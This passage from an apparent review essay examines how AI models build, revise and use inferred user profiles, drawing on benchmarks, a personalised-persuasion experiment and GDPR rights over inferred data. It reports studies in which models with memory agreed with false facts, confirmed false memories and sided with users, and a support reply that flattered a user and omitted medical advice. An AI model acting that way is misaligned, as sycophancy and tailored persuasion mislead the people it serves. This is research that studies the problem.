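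Long profiles are also harder to revise. If Marta's profile contains 125 inferences, her move to internal audit might undermine a dozen of them, and the model would have to find all of them.

### Changing without evidence

In *BeliefShift*, Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) tried to measure both faults at once. Their benchmark has 2,400 simulated histories of 10 to 50 sessions, on health, politics, personal values and products. After every session, annotators scored the user's position on several issues from −1 to +1, and the model had to estimate the same scores. Some sessions include new evidence that changes the user's mind, while others include none and test whether the model will shift anyway.

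The clearest of the four measures is the evidence sensitivity index:

index = share of evidence sessions in which the model's estimate moved − share of no-evidence sessions in which it moved

A model that changed its estimate in 80% of evidence sessions and 30% of the others would score +0.50, while one that changed it equally often in both would score 0, however well it kept up with real changes. When the models could also retrieve earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored +0.63, GPT-4o +0.42 and the small LLaMA-3 8B +0.19. All seven models date from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence about current ones. The index also doesn't show the two rates separately, so a score of +0.42 could mean 92% and 50%, or 42% and 0%.

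Myakala and colleagues conclude that models which follow real changes well are bad at resisting unwarranted ones. GPT-4o fits this, with the best score for following changes (0.83) and nearly the worst for resisting drift (0.61). But among the other six models, those that were better at following changes also tended to be better at resisting drift.

The drift score has a more basic problem. It should catch a model whose estimate moves while the user's actual position stays the same, but it gives that model a perfect 1. The published formula multiplies the movement in the estimate by the movement in the user's position, so the product is zero no matter how far the estimate moved.

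BeliefShift also rewards something different from what a user model needs. People change their minds for bad reasons or for none. If Marta decides on a whim that she likes long replies after all, the assistant should write longer replies. It needs evidence that she has changed her mind, but not that she had a good reason to.

### Storing the grounds with the belief

If a profile contains only conclusions, a model revising it cannot identify which ones are well supported. Two recent systems store more than the conclusions.

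Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, trained a small model to write a user's memory as records with four fields. For Marta they might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents figures to clients | Messages 12 and 57 | Work | Superseded |
| Works in internal audit | Message 340 | Work | Active |
| Wants short replies | Message 8 | Always | Active |
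| Has a preference about small talk | User's instruction | Always | Retracted |

"Superseded" means a later preference or fact has replaced the claim. "Retracted" means the user asked the assistant to stop using the claim, which may still be true. The scope field would have helped with Mei Ling, whose preference for stories might have applied only to breakups.

A second model answers the user from these records. On 5,000 questions from the PersonaMem-v2 benchmark, HabitusMem scored 53.7% with one answering model and 48.4% with another, nearly five points ahead of the best competing memory system both times. The answering models scored higher when given the full history, at 56.9% and about 52%. On VitaBench 2.0, where the model has to place orders and make bookings, HabitusMem's average reward was slightly lower than the full history's with one model (0.33 against 0.34) and higher with the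 other (0.36 against 0.31).

The extra fields contributed little to this. A version trained to write plain bullet points scored only 1.3 and 1.9 points lower on PersonaMem-v2. Training the writer to update earlier records didn't clearly help either, because removing that part of the training raised accuracy slightly with one answering model and lowered it slightly with the other. Most of the gain came from teaching the writer to select what mattered for the user's current request. In use, HabitusMem writes new records from the stored conversations whenever the request or the history changes, instead of revising the old ones, so an old mistake doesn't become permanent.

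Lu and colleagues also tested the fields directly with small invented cases. When a user had replaced a preference, both answering models gave the right answer in 9 of 10 cases. When a user had withdrawn one, the writer marked it as retracted in all 10, but one answering model followed the retraction in only 1 case and the other in 2. Guo and colleagues' finding about reminders suggests one possible reason for these failures, since a record that marks a preference as retracted still has to mention it.

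*PreCoMem* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives every belief a confidence between 0 and 1 instead of a status. The system compares each new message with the memories it has retrieved and calculates a surprise score, which rises with how much the message differs from them in meaning and how much it contradicts them. It lowers the score when no memory is clearly the best match, because the message may then be unrelated to any of them.

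The score decides what happens next:

- At 0.2 or below, the system strengthens the beliefs that the message supports.
- Between 0.2 and 0.6, it stores a new hypothesis with a confidence of 0.50 to 0.70. The hypothesis becomes a fact if further support takes it to 0.80, and most hypotheses fade without support.
- Above 0.6, it records a new fact and weakens the beliefs that the message contradicts.

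The weakening follows a simple rule:

new confidence = old confidence × e^(−surprise × severity)

Severity is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how badly the message contradicts that belief. Suppose "presents figures to clients" stands at 0.90, and Marta's remark about internal audit has a surprise of 0.8 and a severity of 0.9. The belief falls to 0.90 × e^(−0.8 × 0.9), or 0.44. A second such remark would lower it to 0.21. The remark's severity for the belief that she likes short replies is near zero, so that belief hardly changes. The formula is meant to change only the beliefs that the evidence affects.

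Zhong and colleagues tested whether models make such revisions, using dialogues in which a simulated user's preference gradually reverses amid irrelevant chatter. After the change, PreCoMem recovered to 84% accuracy, compared with 78% to 80% for the three closest competing methods. It reached only 72% without the hypothesis stage and 77% without the correction step, so keeping an uncertain idea for later mattered at least as much as correcting a wrong one. The researchers designed this test themselves, and it has only five simulated users. On LongMemEval-S, an established benchmark, PreCoMem scored nearly five points higher than a strong competing method on questions where a newer fact replaces an older one.

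Neither system clearly solves the problem HorizonBench poses. PreCoMem corrects a belief when a message contradicts it, but "my restaurant burned down" doesn't contradict "likes stories". HabitusMem's writer could in principle infer that the preference had changed, though GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon did badly when they had to record changed preferences in notes. Li and colleagues tested another memory system, Mem0, which did no better than the full history.

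PreCoMem's hypothesis stage could still be a good place to record a change the user has only implied. After Marta's remark, the assistant could store "may no longer want help with slides" at low confidence and ask her about it the next time it matters. As designed, PreCoMem waits for her to bring it up.

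## Does a user model make responses fit the person better?

A claim in a user model can be true, well supported and up to date, and still not be worth using for a particular request. If Marta asks her assistant how long to boil an egg, a reply that mentions she is an accountant will be worse than one that leaves it out, even though her profile is correct. Over-personalisation means using information about a user, true or not, where it does not belong or at the cost of accuracy.

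An accurate case formulation may lack treatment utility, meaning that it does not help the patient. A user model may likewise be accurate without improving replies. The obvious test is to compare replies written with information about the person, without it, and with information about somebody else. Researchers have tried all three, and the results depend heavily on who judges the replies.

### Memories the assistant didn't need

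Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, tested whether giving a model memories makes it over-personalise. They took 20 users from an existing collection of long conversations and used language models to write 1,700 test items, which human reviewers then checked. Six models answered the items with no memory and with each of four memory systems. The items cover three faults:

- Irrelevance (418 items) means bringing up the user when the question doesn't call for it. Some questions have nothing to do with the user, such as a keen cook asking how HTTP differs from HTTPS. Others are bait, because they touch on one of the user's interests without being about the user.
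- Repetition (882 items) means giving nearly the same answer to different questions about one interest.
- Sycophancy (400 items) means accepting a false fact, confirming a memory that the system doesn't have, or taking the user's side in a moral dispute whatever the circumstances.

A language model scored the replies for irrelevance and sycophancy. Software scored repetition by measuring how similar the answers were in meaning. Higher scores are better throughout, and the ranges below cover the four memory systems.

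| Fault | GPT-4o-mini, no memory | GPT-4o-mini, with memory | Gemini 2.5 Flash, no memory | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance: unrelated question | 99.9 | 38.0 to 77.6 | 99.6 | 25.7 to 69.0 |
| Irrelevance: bait | 99.6 | 36.6 to 59.0 | 95.2 | 22.4 to 40.2 |
| Repetition | 71.9 | 54.0 to 63.3 | 63.5 | 40.0 to 52.8 |
| Sycophancy: false fact | 81.0 | 37.8 to 44.4 | 88.6 | 55.8 to 62.0 |
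| Sycophancy: moral dispute | 83.4 | 43.4 to 51.0 | 87.8 | 56.2 to 67.0 |
| Sycophancy: false memory | 68.5 | 22.2 to 26.8 | 26.4 | 14.0 to 17.1 |

Adding memory lowered every model's overall score, by between 26.2% and 61.1%. Part of this drop comes from how the score is calculated. A third of it measures irrelevance, and a model with no information about the user's cooking can't mention it in an answer about HTTP, so it gets a near-perfect irrelevance score regardless of its judgement. Leaving irrelevance out reduces the loss from 51% to 40% for GPT-4o-mini with the memory system MemU, and from 53% to 33% for Gemini.

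Repetition is also not always a fault. If a user likes short answers with gardening examples, good answers to her gardening questions will resemble one another.

The results on the false-fact items are the most worrying. GPT-4o-mini's score on them roughly halved when it had memories of the user. The false statement is in the question itself, so the model has the same opportunity to correct it with or without memory. Something about having the user's history made the model more inclined to agree with the false statement.

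Hu and colleagues found two likely causes. The memory systems nearly always retrieved something, even when nothing stored was relevant, and the models gave each word of memory more than twice as much attention as each word of the question. Retrieving only closely related memories wouldn't solve this, because the memories retrieved for the bait questions were closely related.

A memory system can be good at recall and still over-personalise. With GPT-4o-mini, a system called MEMOS correctly answered 78% of questions about users' past conversations, compared with 49% for simple retrieval. Simple retrieval did better on over-personalisation, scoring 56.0 to MEMOS's 41.9. Some fixes, such as reminding the model to check whether a memory is relevant, improved the over-personalisation score by up to 20% but lowered recall by as much as 8.5%. Fixes that preserved recall improved the over-personalisation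 score by at most 6.7%.

Hu and colleagues treat the score without memory as an upper bound for these fixes. It is a slightly odd target, because the easiest way to reach it is to delete the user model.

The two models in the table are old, and newer results are less uniform. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built 200 user histories from anonymised social media activity. They warn of an "over-personalization tax", meaning that as models get better at using context, they may also use it too often. But they found that adding a memory module affected models differently, sometimes in opposite directions, so memory doesn't always make over-personalisation worse.

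### Models find too much relevant

Zhang and colleagues, whose study of attribute extraction is described earlier, also asked which attributes should influence a reply. They paired each of 41 requests with the profiles of four real ChatGPT users. Three people and five models then judged 3,969 combinations of a request and an attribute.

Each person marked about 20% of the attributes as relevant, while the models marked 40% to 60%. More than 60% of the attributes that a model marked as relevant were ones that most of the people had rejected.

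The models agreed with one another (average kappa .597) more than the people did (.426), and agreement between models and people was lowest (.300). A developer who checked one model's choices against another's would therefore overestimate how well they match people's choices.

Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that at least two of the three people accepted about 18% of the attributes. A rule that never personalised anything would therefore have matched the majority about 82% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate of the five models, matched the majority 72% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 68% of the time. The share of relevant attributes is probably lower in ordinary use, because the researchers dropped pairings in which a model found fewer than two candidates.

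The instructions may have contributed to the gap, because they defined an attribute as relevant if it would affect the reply in any way. Read literally, that definition favours the models' answer, since almost anything about a person could change a word of the reply. The people seem to have applied a stricter standard, closer to whether the attribute would make the reply better.

Models can learn from people's judgements which user attributes are relevant to a question. In one example, a user described in the profile as creative asks how a mode differs from a scale in music theory. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, first marked creativity as relevant because the reply could include creative examples. After training on people's judgements, it marked creativity as irrelevant because a basic definition should be the same for everyone. Across its choices, people agreed with 61% of the attributes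 it selected, up from 27% before training, but it missed about a third of the attributes they wanted, up from 6%.

### Personalised against generic replies

Choosing the right attributes doesn't guarantee a better reply. Zhang and colleagues had the models write personalised replies using only the attributes that most of the three raters had judged relevant, so the models didn't have to choose them. The same raters compared these replies with generic ones on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the generic reply) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalised one).

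The personalised reply was judged no better in 54.6% of cases. This includes ties, so it doesn't mean that personalisation usually did harm. The average rating was 3.18, slightly in favour of personalisation. Personalisation made replies slightly better for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but worse for two open models.

The five models also acted as judges, and all of them were more favourable than the people, with average ratings from 3.41 to 4.02. One reason is that some models reward openings that mention the user, such as "Given your interest in machine learning". The people were indifferent to these. The models that used such openings most in their own replies also tended to reward them most as judges, so a company that uses the same model as both assistant and judge may be rewarding that model's habits. With only five models, this pattern could be partly due to chance.

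The human ratings aren't a firm standard either. The correlation between the three people's ratings was only about .33. Among the model judges, Llama 3.3 70B had the highest correlation with their average, at .38, but it also gave the most inflated scores. More importantly, the three people were guessing what somebody else would prefer. One of them might see no value in a reply that mentions asthma, even though the user has asthma and would find it useful.

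### A case formulation before every reply

The work closest to clinical practice is by Han, Cho and Bak (2026), in *MindTailor*. Their system replies to people who ask for emotional support on Reddit. It reads the person's new post, retrieves up to five related posts from the previous year, and writes a case formulation with four parts:

- a profile of the person, including vulnerabilities and strengths
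- the underlying concern, including the emotional mechanism behind the stated problem
- the historical context, meaning the events that set the problem off and the patterns that maintain it
- a blueprint for the reply, covering its tone and what to acknowledge or avoid

The first three parts cover mostly the same topics as a clinician's formulation, and the fourth resembles a treatment plan. The system then drafts a reply. Three simulated counsellors criticise the draft from different therapeutic viewpoints, and the system makes at most two of their suggested changes in each round.

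Han and colleagues tested the system on 798 posts. In most of their experiments, Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, wrote the replies, and GPT-4o-mini chose the better of two.

In the test most like the Oslo study of matched and mismatched formulations, Han and colleagues gave the system other people's histories. The reply based on the person's own history won 78.05% of the time, where 50% would mean that the history made no difference. But the researchers had picked the most dissimilar histories they could find, which made the test easy. A judge needs very little insight to choose between a reply based on Marta's history and one based on the posts of a man recovering from alcoholism. Perry and colleagues' test was harder because they mismatched patients with the same diagnosis.

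GPT-4o-mini also rated the replies out of 5. The full system averaged 4.21, and a version with no formulation and no criticism from the counsellors averaged 4.04. With somebody else's history, the average fell to 3.46. The swapped history therefore lowered the score by 0.75, more than four times the 0.17 that the formulation and criticism added. Real errors are usually subtler than a swapped history, but this is still a reason to leave out doubtful claims.

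Another experiment replaced the formulation with a simpler persona that the model inferred from the same posts. The formulation won 66.92% of comparisons when both versions had the counsellors' criticism, and 70.53% when only the formulation version had it. The formulation may have won because it explained the person's problem, but it also contained instructions for the reply, which the persona presumably didn't. Removing any single part of the formulation made little difference. The full version won 56.06% of comparisons against one without the underlying concern, the part that explains the person's problem, and 54.89% against one without the blueprint.

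All these percentages could change with a different judge model. GPT-4o-mini preferred the full system's replies to those from a plain prompt containing the person's history 75% of the time. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, judging the same replies, preferred the full system's only 56% of the time.

### What the support seekers preferred

Han and colleagues then had 50 support seekers each rate four replies to their own post, without knowing which system had written them. Zhang and colleagues could not ask the people concerned. Two of the competing systems, MentalAgora and ES-VR, had no access to earlier posts.

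| System | Earlier posts | Personalisation (1 to 5) | Helpfulness (1 to 5) | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Yes | 3.12 | 2.82 | 2.96 |
| MentalAgora | No | 3.40 | 3.56 | 2.58 |
| ES-VR | No | 3.46 | 3.30 | 2.42 |
| MindTailor | Yes | 3.70 | 3.56 | 2.04 |

MindTailor came first overall and tied for first on helpfulness. Its lead over ES-VR on personalisation was 0.24 points, which is small given the published margins of error for the two averages, 0.18 and 0.14.

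More surprisingly, the seekers found the plain prompt's replies less personal than those of two systems that had no information about them beyond the post, even though the plain prompt included the person's history and an instruction to personalise. Perhaps a reply feels personal when it responds closely to what someone has just written, whether or not it uses their past.

The study also can't separate the effect of the formulation from the effect of the editing. MindTailor's replies had been edited through rounds of criticism, and in a separate test they beat the unedited drafts 77% of the time. No seeker rated a reply based on a stranger's history, which would have been the best check on the Forer effect.

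### Why a winning formulation may still be false

The swapped-history test shows that the personal content mattered, since statements that fit everybody would have done about as well with a stranger's history. It doesn't show that the formulation was right. Suppose one formulation attributes Marta's panic to fear of contempt, and another attributes it to perfectionism she developed at university. An assistant using either would write something kind about mistakes at work, and either reply would beat one based on a lonely teenager's posts. To test the explanation, a researcher would have to keep Marta's history the same, change only the proposed mechanism, and see whether the replies got worse.

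Han and colleagues acknowledge errors in some of the formulations. The system merged separate statements into quotations the person never wrote, rated posts with explicit crisis language as low risk, and got dates wrong by a year. An assistant could make any of these mistakes and still write the reply people prefer.

One case that Han and colleagues print as a success suggests how. A person with a physical job in a hot workplace asks why they crash after work. They skip lunch because their medication suppresses hunger, and they are taking less of it than prescribed while slowly increasing the dose. In an earlier post, they said they feared medication because they had seen people close to them struggle with substance use. The formulation attributes this fear to "personal loss", though the printed posts, which Han and colleagues paraphrased to protect the writer, mention no loss. The reply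 then praises the person's "thoughtful, cautious approach" to the medication and suggests snacks, cooling breaks and talking to others in the community.

The personalised reply, as printed, doesn't suggest talking to a doctor, although the replies from MentalAgora and ES-VR, which had no information about the person's fear, both do. The personalised reply probably feels better to read, but it may have left out the most useful advice because the system had information about what the person would like to hear.

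### Predicting what people went on to write

A prediction about a person can be checked against what they did, without relying on anyone's preference. Gulaya (2026), in *Beyond Recall*, tried this with the autobiographies of 14 historical figures, from Saint Augustine to the Dakota writer Zitkala-Ša. Gulaya's own system, BaseLayer, used half of each book to write a description of about 5,000 words of how the person reasons. Claude Haiku 4.5 then used the description to predict how the person would respond to situations from the other half. Five language models scored each prediction from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the book.

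For 13 of the 14, Gulaya also gave Haiku a description of the wrong person:

| Description that Haiku received | Change in score from no description |
|---|---|
| The right person | +0.35 |
| Another person, chosen at random | +0.15 |
| A person from a distant culture and period | −0.25 |

The right description did best, but a random stranger's description produced more than 40% of that gain. If Gulaya had compared the right description only with the most distant one, as Han and colleagues did with histories, the personal content would have looked much more important.

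The scoring rules make even the +0.35 hard to interpret. A refusal to answer scored 1 and a wrong prediction scored 2. Without any description, 41% of Haiku's replies contained a refusal or something like one. A description can therefore raise the average just by making Haiku guess more often, even if the guesses are wrong. If about a third of the replies changed from a refusal to a wrong guess, that alone would give +0.35.

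By contrast, when Haiku was given a wrong description, it pointed out in 60.6% of replies that the description didn't match the person named in the question, and it often declined to predict. The mismatch is easy to notice when the description is of a 16th-century conquistador and the question is about Mary Seacole, a 19th-century nurse. An assistant that confused Marta's profile with a colleague's would have far fewer clues to its mistake.

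A prediction can also be right for the wrong reason. One question, from Bernal Díaz del Castillo's account of the conquest of Mexico, was about Hernán Cortés being offered physical help on the steps of an Aztec temple. Given the right description, Haiku predicted that he would refuse because accepting would look weak in front of the men, and this scored 4.8. Given a description of Sunity Devee, an Indian memoirist of around 1900, it also predicted a refusal, but out of spiritual discipline and simplicity, and this scored 4.6. A clinician's false explanation can pass a behavioural test in the same way, so Marta's psychologist would need several predictions that rival explanations don't share.

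Gulaya developed the system being tested and so has an interest in the result, and language models wrote the questions and answers and assigned the scores. To Gulaya's credit, the paper also reports less flattering comparisons. For the nine subjects least familiar to Haiku, giving it the entire first half of the book raised the score by 0.91 points, compared with 0.68 for the description alone, though the description is about 25 times shorter.

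### Tailored arguments that change decisions

An assistant can also use what it knows about someone to persuade them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 American investors rank three anonymised drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with GPT-5.4, and rank them again. The researchers chose companies that were about equally defensible and told the AI in advance which ranking to argue for, rotating through all six possible rankings, so its advice did not depend on what suited the participant.

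For half the participants, the AI tied its arguments to their age, job, income, household and values. It might tell someone they would "rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". The order of the arguments and the evidence about the companies stayed the same. Separately, the AI matched its style to the personalities of half the participants.

When the AI tailored its responses to people's circumstances, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without that tailoring. Their new rankings also moved closer to the AI's. Matching the person's style had no clear effect.

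Participants who received the tailored arguments rated the AI no differently on seven measures, including the quality of its replies, its correctness and its trustworthiness. They noticed the tailoring but evidently still changed their minds, and their rating of how much the AI had influenced them rose from 4.46 to 5.20 out of 7.

The people who disagreed most with the AI at the start moved furthest towards its ranking, even though they rated its advice less correct than others did. Some of that movement is simply because they had further to go, but it is still strange that they moved more towards advice they rated lower.

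This finding is limited because participants had no money at stake and gave their second ranking straight after the conversation. Tailoring also did not detectably change how likely they said they were to invest in each company. It may have changed how they ranked three similar options more than what they would do with their savings.

Even so, the experiment shows why influence is a bad measure of success for a user model. A company that counted how often users revised their choices would have concluded that personalisation made its assistant far better. User ratings didn't change, so a company that relied on them might have assumed that personalisation had no effect. Neither measure could show whether users' rankings improved, and in this task no ranking was better than another.

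Rahman and colleagues recommend measuring changes in users' decisions separately from their opinions of the AI. This would show whether the AI influenced users, but not whether the influence helped them. To test that, a researcher could use questions with known answers and have the assistant argue for the right answer with some people and a wrong one with others. If tailoring increases acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, the user model has made the assistant more persuasive without making its advice fit people better.

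## Can users see and correct what a model has inferred about them?

A psychologist can test part of a formulation by showing it to the person it describes. In collaborative formulation, the clinician offers a tentative account, the client disputes or amends it, and both use the result to plan treatment. *The Impact of Case Formulation in Cognitive Therapy* (Mackenzie, 2000) describes how a British service for people with psychosis did this. The therapist and client filled in a diagram together, and the therapist asked the client to change anything that seemed wrong. The client then thought about it for a week and brought further comments to the next session.

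Suppose Marta's diagram has an arrow from the family dinners to her fear of contempt. She might object that the dinners hardly bothered her and mention, for the first time, a manager who humiliated a colleague over a wrong figure. The manager's behavior is new evidence, which is useful even if the psychologist still suspects the dinners mattered. She could help an assistant in the same way, but only if she can see what it has inferred.

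### How clients react to their formulations

Therapists commonly believe that sharing a formulation eases clients' distress and strengthens the therapeutic relationship. *Impact of case formulation in cognitive behaviour therapy for psychosis* (Chadwick, Williams and Mackenzie, 2003) found little or no effect on clients' distress or on how they saw the relationship. Mackenzie's thesis, which appears to be an earlier account of the same research, describes 13 people with hallucinations or delusions. They rated the relationship more highly over the sessions, but sharing the formulation added no detectable improvement, and their anxiety and depression didn't change significantly. Their therapists, however, felt that the relationship improved when they shared the formulation.

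In interviews, nine clients said the formulation had helped them understand their problems. Six described good feelings, such as reassurance or hope, and six described bad ones, such as sadness or worry. Four described both. Some were upset to see how far back their problems went or couldn't see how to break the patterns in the diagram. Mackenzie interviewed 11 clients, but *Clients' Experience of Case Formulation in Cognitive Behaviour Therapy for Psychosis* (Morberg Pain, 2003) gives the published total as 15, so between 40% and 55% described bad feelings. Mackenzie did the interviews herself and was also a therapist in the study, which may have discouraged criticism.

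Morberg Pain interviewed 13 clients two to three weeks after they received their formulations and found that each had several reactions, some of which had changed over time. If that is typical, a clinician should ask for a client's reaction more than once, and an assistant shouldn't treat a single click on "correct" as final.

How people react to a formulation also depends on its type. In *Case formulation* (2022), Spencer and colleagues interviewed ten people who had received cognitive therapy for a first episode of psychosis. Diagrams of what kept the problem going could feel like blame, but they also showed people what they could change. Accounts that went back to childhood relieved people of blame but could leave them feeling damaged and powerless. Therapists invited the participants at the end of treatment, so the study probably missed anyone who left treatment because they disliked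 the process.

Service users often feel relief, too. *An Updated Systematic Review and Meta‐Synthesis of Service User's Experiences* cites 13 publications in which people receiving therapy for psychosis valued formulation because it helped them understand upsetting experiences. One person said that seeing it on paper meant "knowing that I wasn't crazy".

Neither relief nor distress shows whether a formulation is true. The number and kind of amendments would be more informative, but Mackenzie didn't count them and suggested that later researchers should. Marta's psychologist is in the room if the diagram upsets her, but she might be alone when she reads an assistant's profile of her on a memory page.

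### How a General User Model separates observations from inferences

Users can dispute an inference properly only if they can see its basis as well as the claim. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stores both. The General User Model, or GUM, takes in almost any record of what someone does on a computer, such as screenshots, notifications or emails. It stores these records as observations and its conclusions as propositions, and gives each proposition a confidence between 0 and 1. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the proposition that the user is invited gets 1.0, but the proposition that they need to buy or rent a suit gets 0.4 because it isn't stated in the invitation.

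The software's language model first explains what an observation suggests about the user, writes a proposition and rates its own confidence in it. The software then searches for earlier propositions on the same subject. The model compares the old and new propositions, along with their evidence, and rewrites them with higher or lower confidence. The user can open a page of propositions and edit, delete or add to them.

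The rewriting can itself cause over-inference. In one of Shaikh and colleagues' examples, the system records that the user looks at ice cream recipes while writing, with a confidence of 6 out of 10. It then records, also with a confidence of 6, that the user sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The revised proposition is that the user is "regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10. This claim goes further than either record, and sending someone a recipe doesn't prove distraction.

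Shaikh and colleagues tested GUM on the last 200 emails of each of 18 people, who judged 76% of its propositions correct. Versions without the search or the rewriting scored 73% and 74%, so these steps did not detectably improve accuracy. GUM's confidence scores are also less informative than they look. They had a Brier score of 0.17. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 if the proposition is correct, 0 if it isn't), so lower is better. Giving every proposition a confidence of 0.76 would have scored about 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.18 without distinguishing correct propositions from incorrect ones.

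In a second test, five people let the system watch their screens for five days. They judged 79% of the propositions correct, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.17 that would have resulted from giving every proposition a confidence of 0.79. Most of the error came from too little confidence, which is safer than too much, and in the email test every proposition with the highest confidence was correct. Below that level, the scores would be a poor guide to which claims a user should check. One person's GUM treated a phishing email as evidence of their interests and gave the resulting inference fairly high confidence.

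### What ChatGPT users accepted and rejected

GUM's propositions are mainly for other software to use, but Monteiro and colleagues adapted its pipeline to show people what a model could infer from their ChatGPT histories. Their tool, the Reflective Layer, links each inference to the observations behind it and each observation to the original message. In their example, a woman asks for help with a sick-leave note to her manager and mentions that she can still send a client some work that night. The tool infers, with 78% confidence, that she may feel pressure to work while ill. She can follow the links back to her messages and decide whether they suggest that.

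Eighteen regular ChatGPT users in the United States tried the tool, 15 of whom used language models daily. It analysed up to 100 of each person's recent conversations and sorted its inferences into identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. In each category, participants chose one inference that stood out, and the tool added the one it ranked most sensitive among the rest. This gave them 215 inferences to rate.

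The 18 participants judged 77% of the inferences accurate, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5. They were more often curious than distressed, although 14 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. The participants and the tool had picked the most striking and sensitive examples, so these figures don't describe everything a model might infer.

People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences when the inferences also surprised them. Average comfort was 1.74 for the 23 intrusive and surprising inferences, compared with 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but unsurprising. One participant said "Oh, my God, it knows" in response to an inference that she might be socially isolated. She didn't dispute the claim, but she hadn't expected her conversations to reveal it.

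Some of the tool's inferences were wrong. It attributed a detail from a pasted job description to the participant applying for the job, gave another participant someone else's name, and treated a third participant's single request as a habit. Zhang and colleagues found the same kinds of mistake in profiles of real ChatGPT users. The links to the original messages helped Monteiro and colleagues' participants see whether the tool had misread something or invented it.

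However, participants didn't welcome every accurate inference. They thought 23 of the 166 accurate inferences weren't useful for the system to know. One person used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no reason for it to remember anything about family or emotions. Others were uncomfortable with accurate inferences about gender identity or unpublished research.

Participants' comfort also varied with who would use an inference and for what. Their average comfort was 3.75 for ChatGPT's provider improving later conversations, 2.58 for advertisers choosing what to show them, and 2.34 for outside tools acting on their behalf. Each question paired a recipient with a use, so the ratings can't show which mattered more.

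Monteiro and colleagues conclude that a single opt-out can't meet all these objections. They recommend different controls for different problems:

| Objection | Example | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| The inference is wrong | A single request became a habit | Correct or withdraw it |
| It is right, but the user wants it kept private | Unpublished research | Restrict its use, or avoid making such inferences |
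| It mattered only for one task | Details needed in one chat | Let it expire |
| Someone else would use it | An advertiser targets a weakness | Ask the user to approve each recipient and use |

Monteiro and colleagues also suggest showing users the evidence for a new inference and letting them accept or reject it before the system relies on it. This resembles collaborative formulation, but a clinician reviews one formulation with a client, whereas an assistant might produce a hundred inferences. They acknowledge that constant requests for approval could become burdensome. It would make more sense to ask only about inferences that are sensitive or likely to change a reply.

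The study is limited because its participants were mostly young and very familiar with AI, and because they saw what the Reflective Layer inferred, which may differ from what ChatGPT itself infers or stores.

### What a correction can and cannot do

Users are best at correcting facts. If Marta's profile still contains "presents figures to clients", she can say that she has changed jobs, and there is no reason to doubt her.

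A vague description is harder to correct because it contains little to dispute. Participants in the GUM email study marked as correct a proposition that someone "is aware of the risks associated with investing", which must be true of most adults. One of them recommended GUM as a replacement for zodiac signs. The Forer effect, people's tendency to accept vague descriptions as accurate about themselves, could explain part of the accuracy reported for GUM (76%) and the Reflective Layer (77%), because neither study included inferences about somebody else for comparison.

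People may also reject a true claim, or want it removed without disputing it. One participant in the GUM screen study said they would hide propositions about ability "even if they were true". A system that treated every deletion as a correction would therefore mistake some true claims for false ones. Separate buttons for "this is wrong" and "don't use this" would avoid this error and let users exclude a true claim without calling it false.

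British guidelines let a psychologist keep a conclusion that the client disputes, but an assistant has a much weaker case for doing so. It usually has less evidence, and Marta asked it for help with slides, not for an account of her fears. If she disputes an inference about her personality, the assistant should stop using it, even if it might be right.

Users never get to see or correct many of the inferences a model makes about them. ChatGPT's memory summary can omit details, and ChatGPT saves most of its notes without being asked, so users may not know there is anything to check. A model can also make an inference while writing a reply and never store it. If an assistant infers that Marta is fragile and softens its criticism of her slides, she may see only the softer criticism and find no entry about the inference on any memory page.

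Deleting a note doesn't necessarily remove the conclusions a system has drawn from it. Suppose an assistant has stored the note "rehearses until two in the morning" about Marta and inferred that she worries about being judged. If she deletes the note, the inference may remain in her profile without its evidence. If she deletes the inference but keeps the conversation, a background process may draw the same conclusion the next time it reads her history.

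GUM stores the links needed to find the inferences that depend on a deleted observation. Shaikh and colleagues tested its accuracy, privacy and usefulness, but they did not test what remained after a deletion. When GUM itself lowers a proposition's confidence to zero, it keeps the proposition for transparency but hides it from searches by default. A similar record of rejected claims could stop a system from making the same inference again, though it would also preserve something the user wanted removed. Even with such a record, a model may still use the rejected claims, as Lu and colleagues found with preferences marked as retracted.

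### Legal rights over inferred data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to see personal data an organisation holds about them and to correct inaccurate data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, publishes guidance on these rights. Its *Right of access* (2025) says people should receive the actual data, "not just summaries", whatever its type or source. A memory page that leaves out details would therefore not be a complete answer to a request.

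An organisation must normally reply to a request within a month, can take two more months if the request is complex, and can't charge for the first copy. It may remove material to protect trade secrets or other people's privacy, but the EDPB warns against using this as a reason to withhold everything.

Mondaq's *The new guidelines on data access requests* reports that the full EDPB guidelines extend the right of access to data that an organisation has observed or derived, as well as data the person provided, although the EDPB's summary doesn't mention inferred data by name. This supports a right to see stored inferences, but the limits of that right are unsettled. In *Tell me something new*, Custers and Vrabec (2024) examine how each GDPR right might apply to inferred data and profiles. They argue that access would tell people little if it excluded inferences, but that including them could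 quickly conflict with trade secrets and other people's privacy.

The right to correct an inference is less certain than the right to see it. In *YS and Others* (2014), decided under the GDPR's predecessor, the EU's Court of Justice held that the legal analysis in a residence application was not itself personal data. One reason was that the applicant could not check and correct it as one would a fact. In *Nowak* (2017), the same court held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were personal data. A user model seems closer to the examiner's comments, because it contains judgements about a particular person.

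Even if an inference counts as personal data, the right to rectification applies to inaccurate data, and it is hard to prove that an inferred motive is inaccurate. Marta could document her new job, but not that she doesn't fear contempt. The GDPR also lets people complete incomplete data with a supplementary statement, so she might at least be able to add her disagreement to the record.

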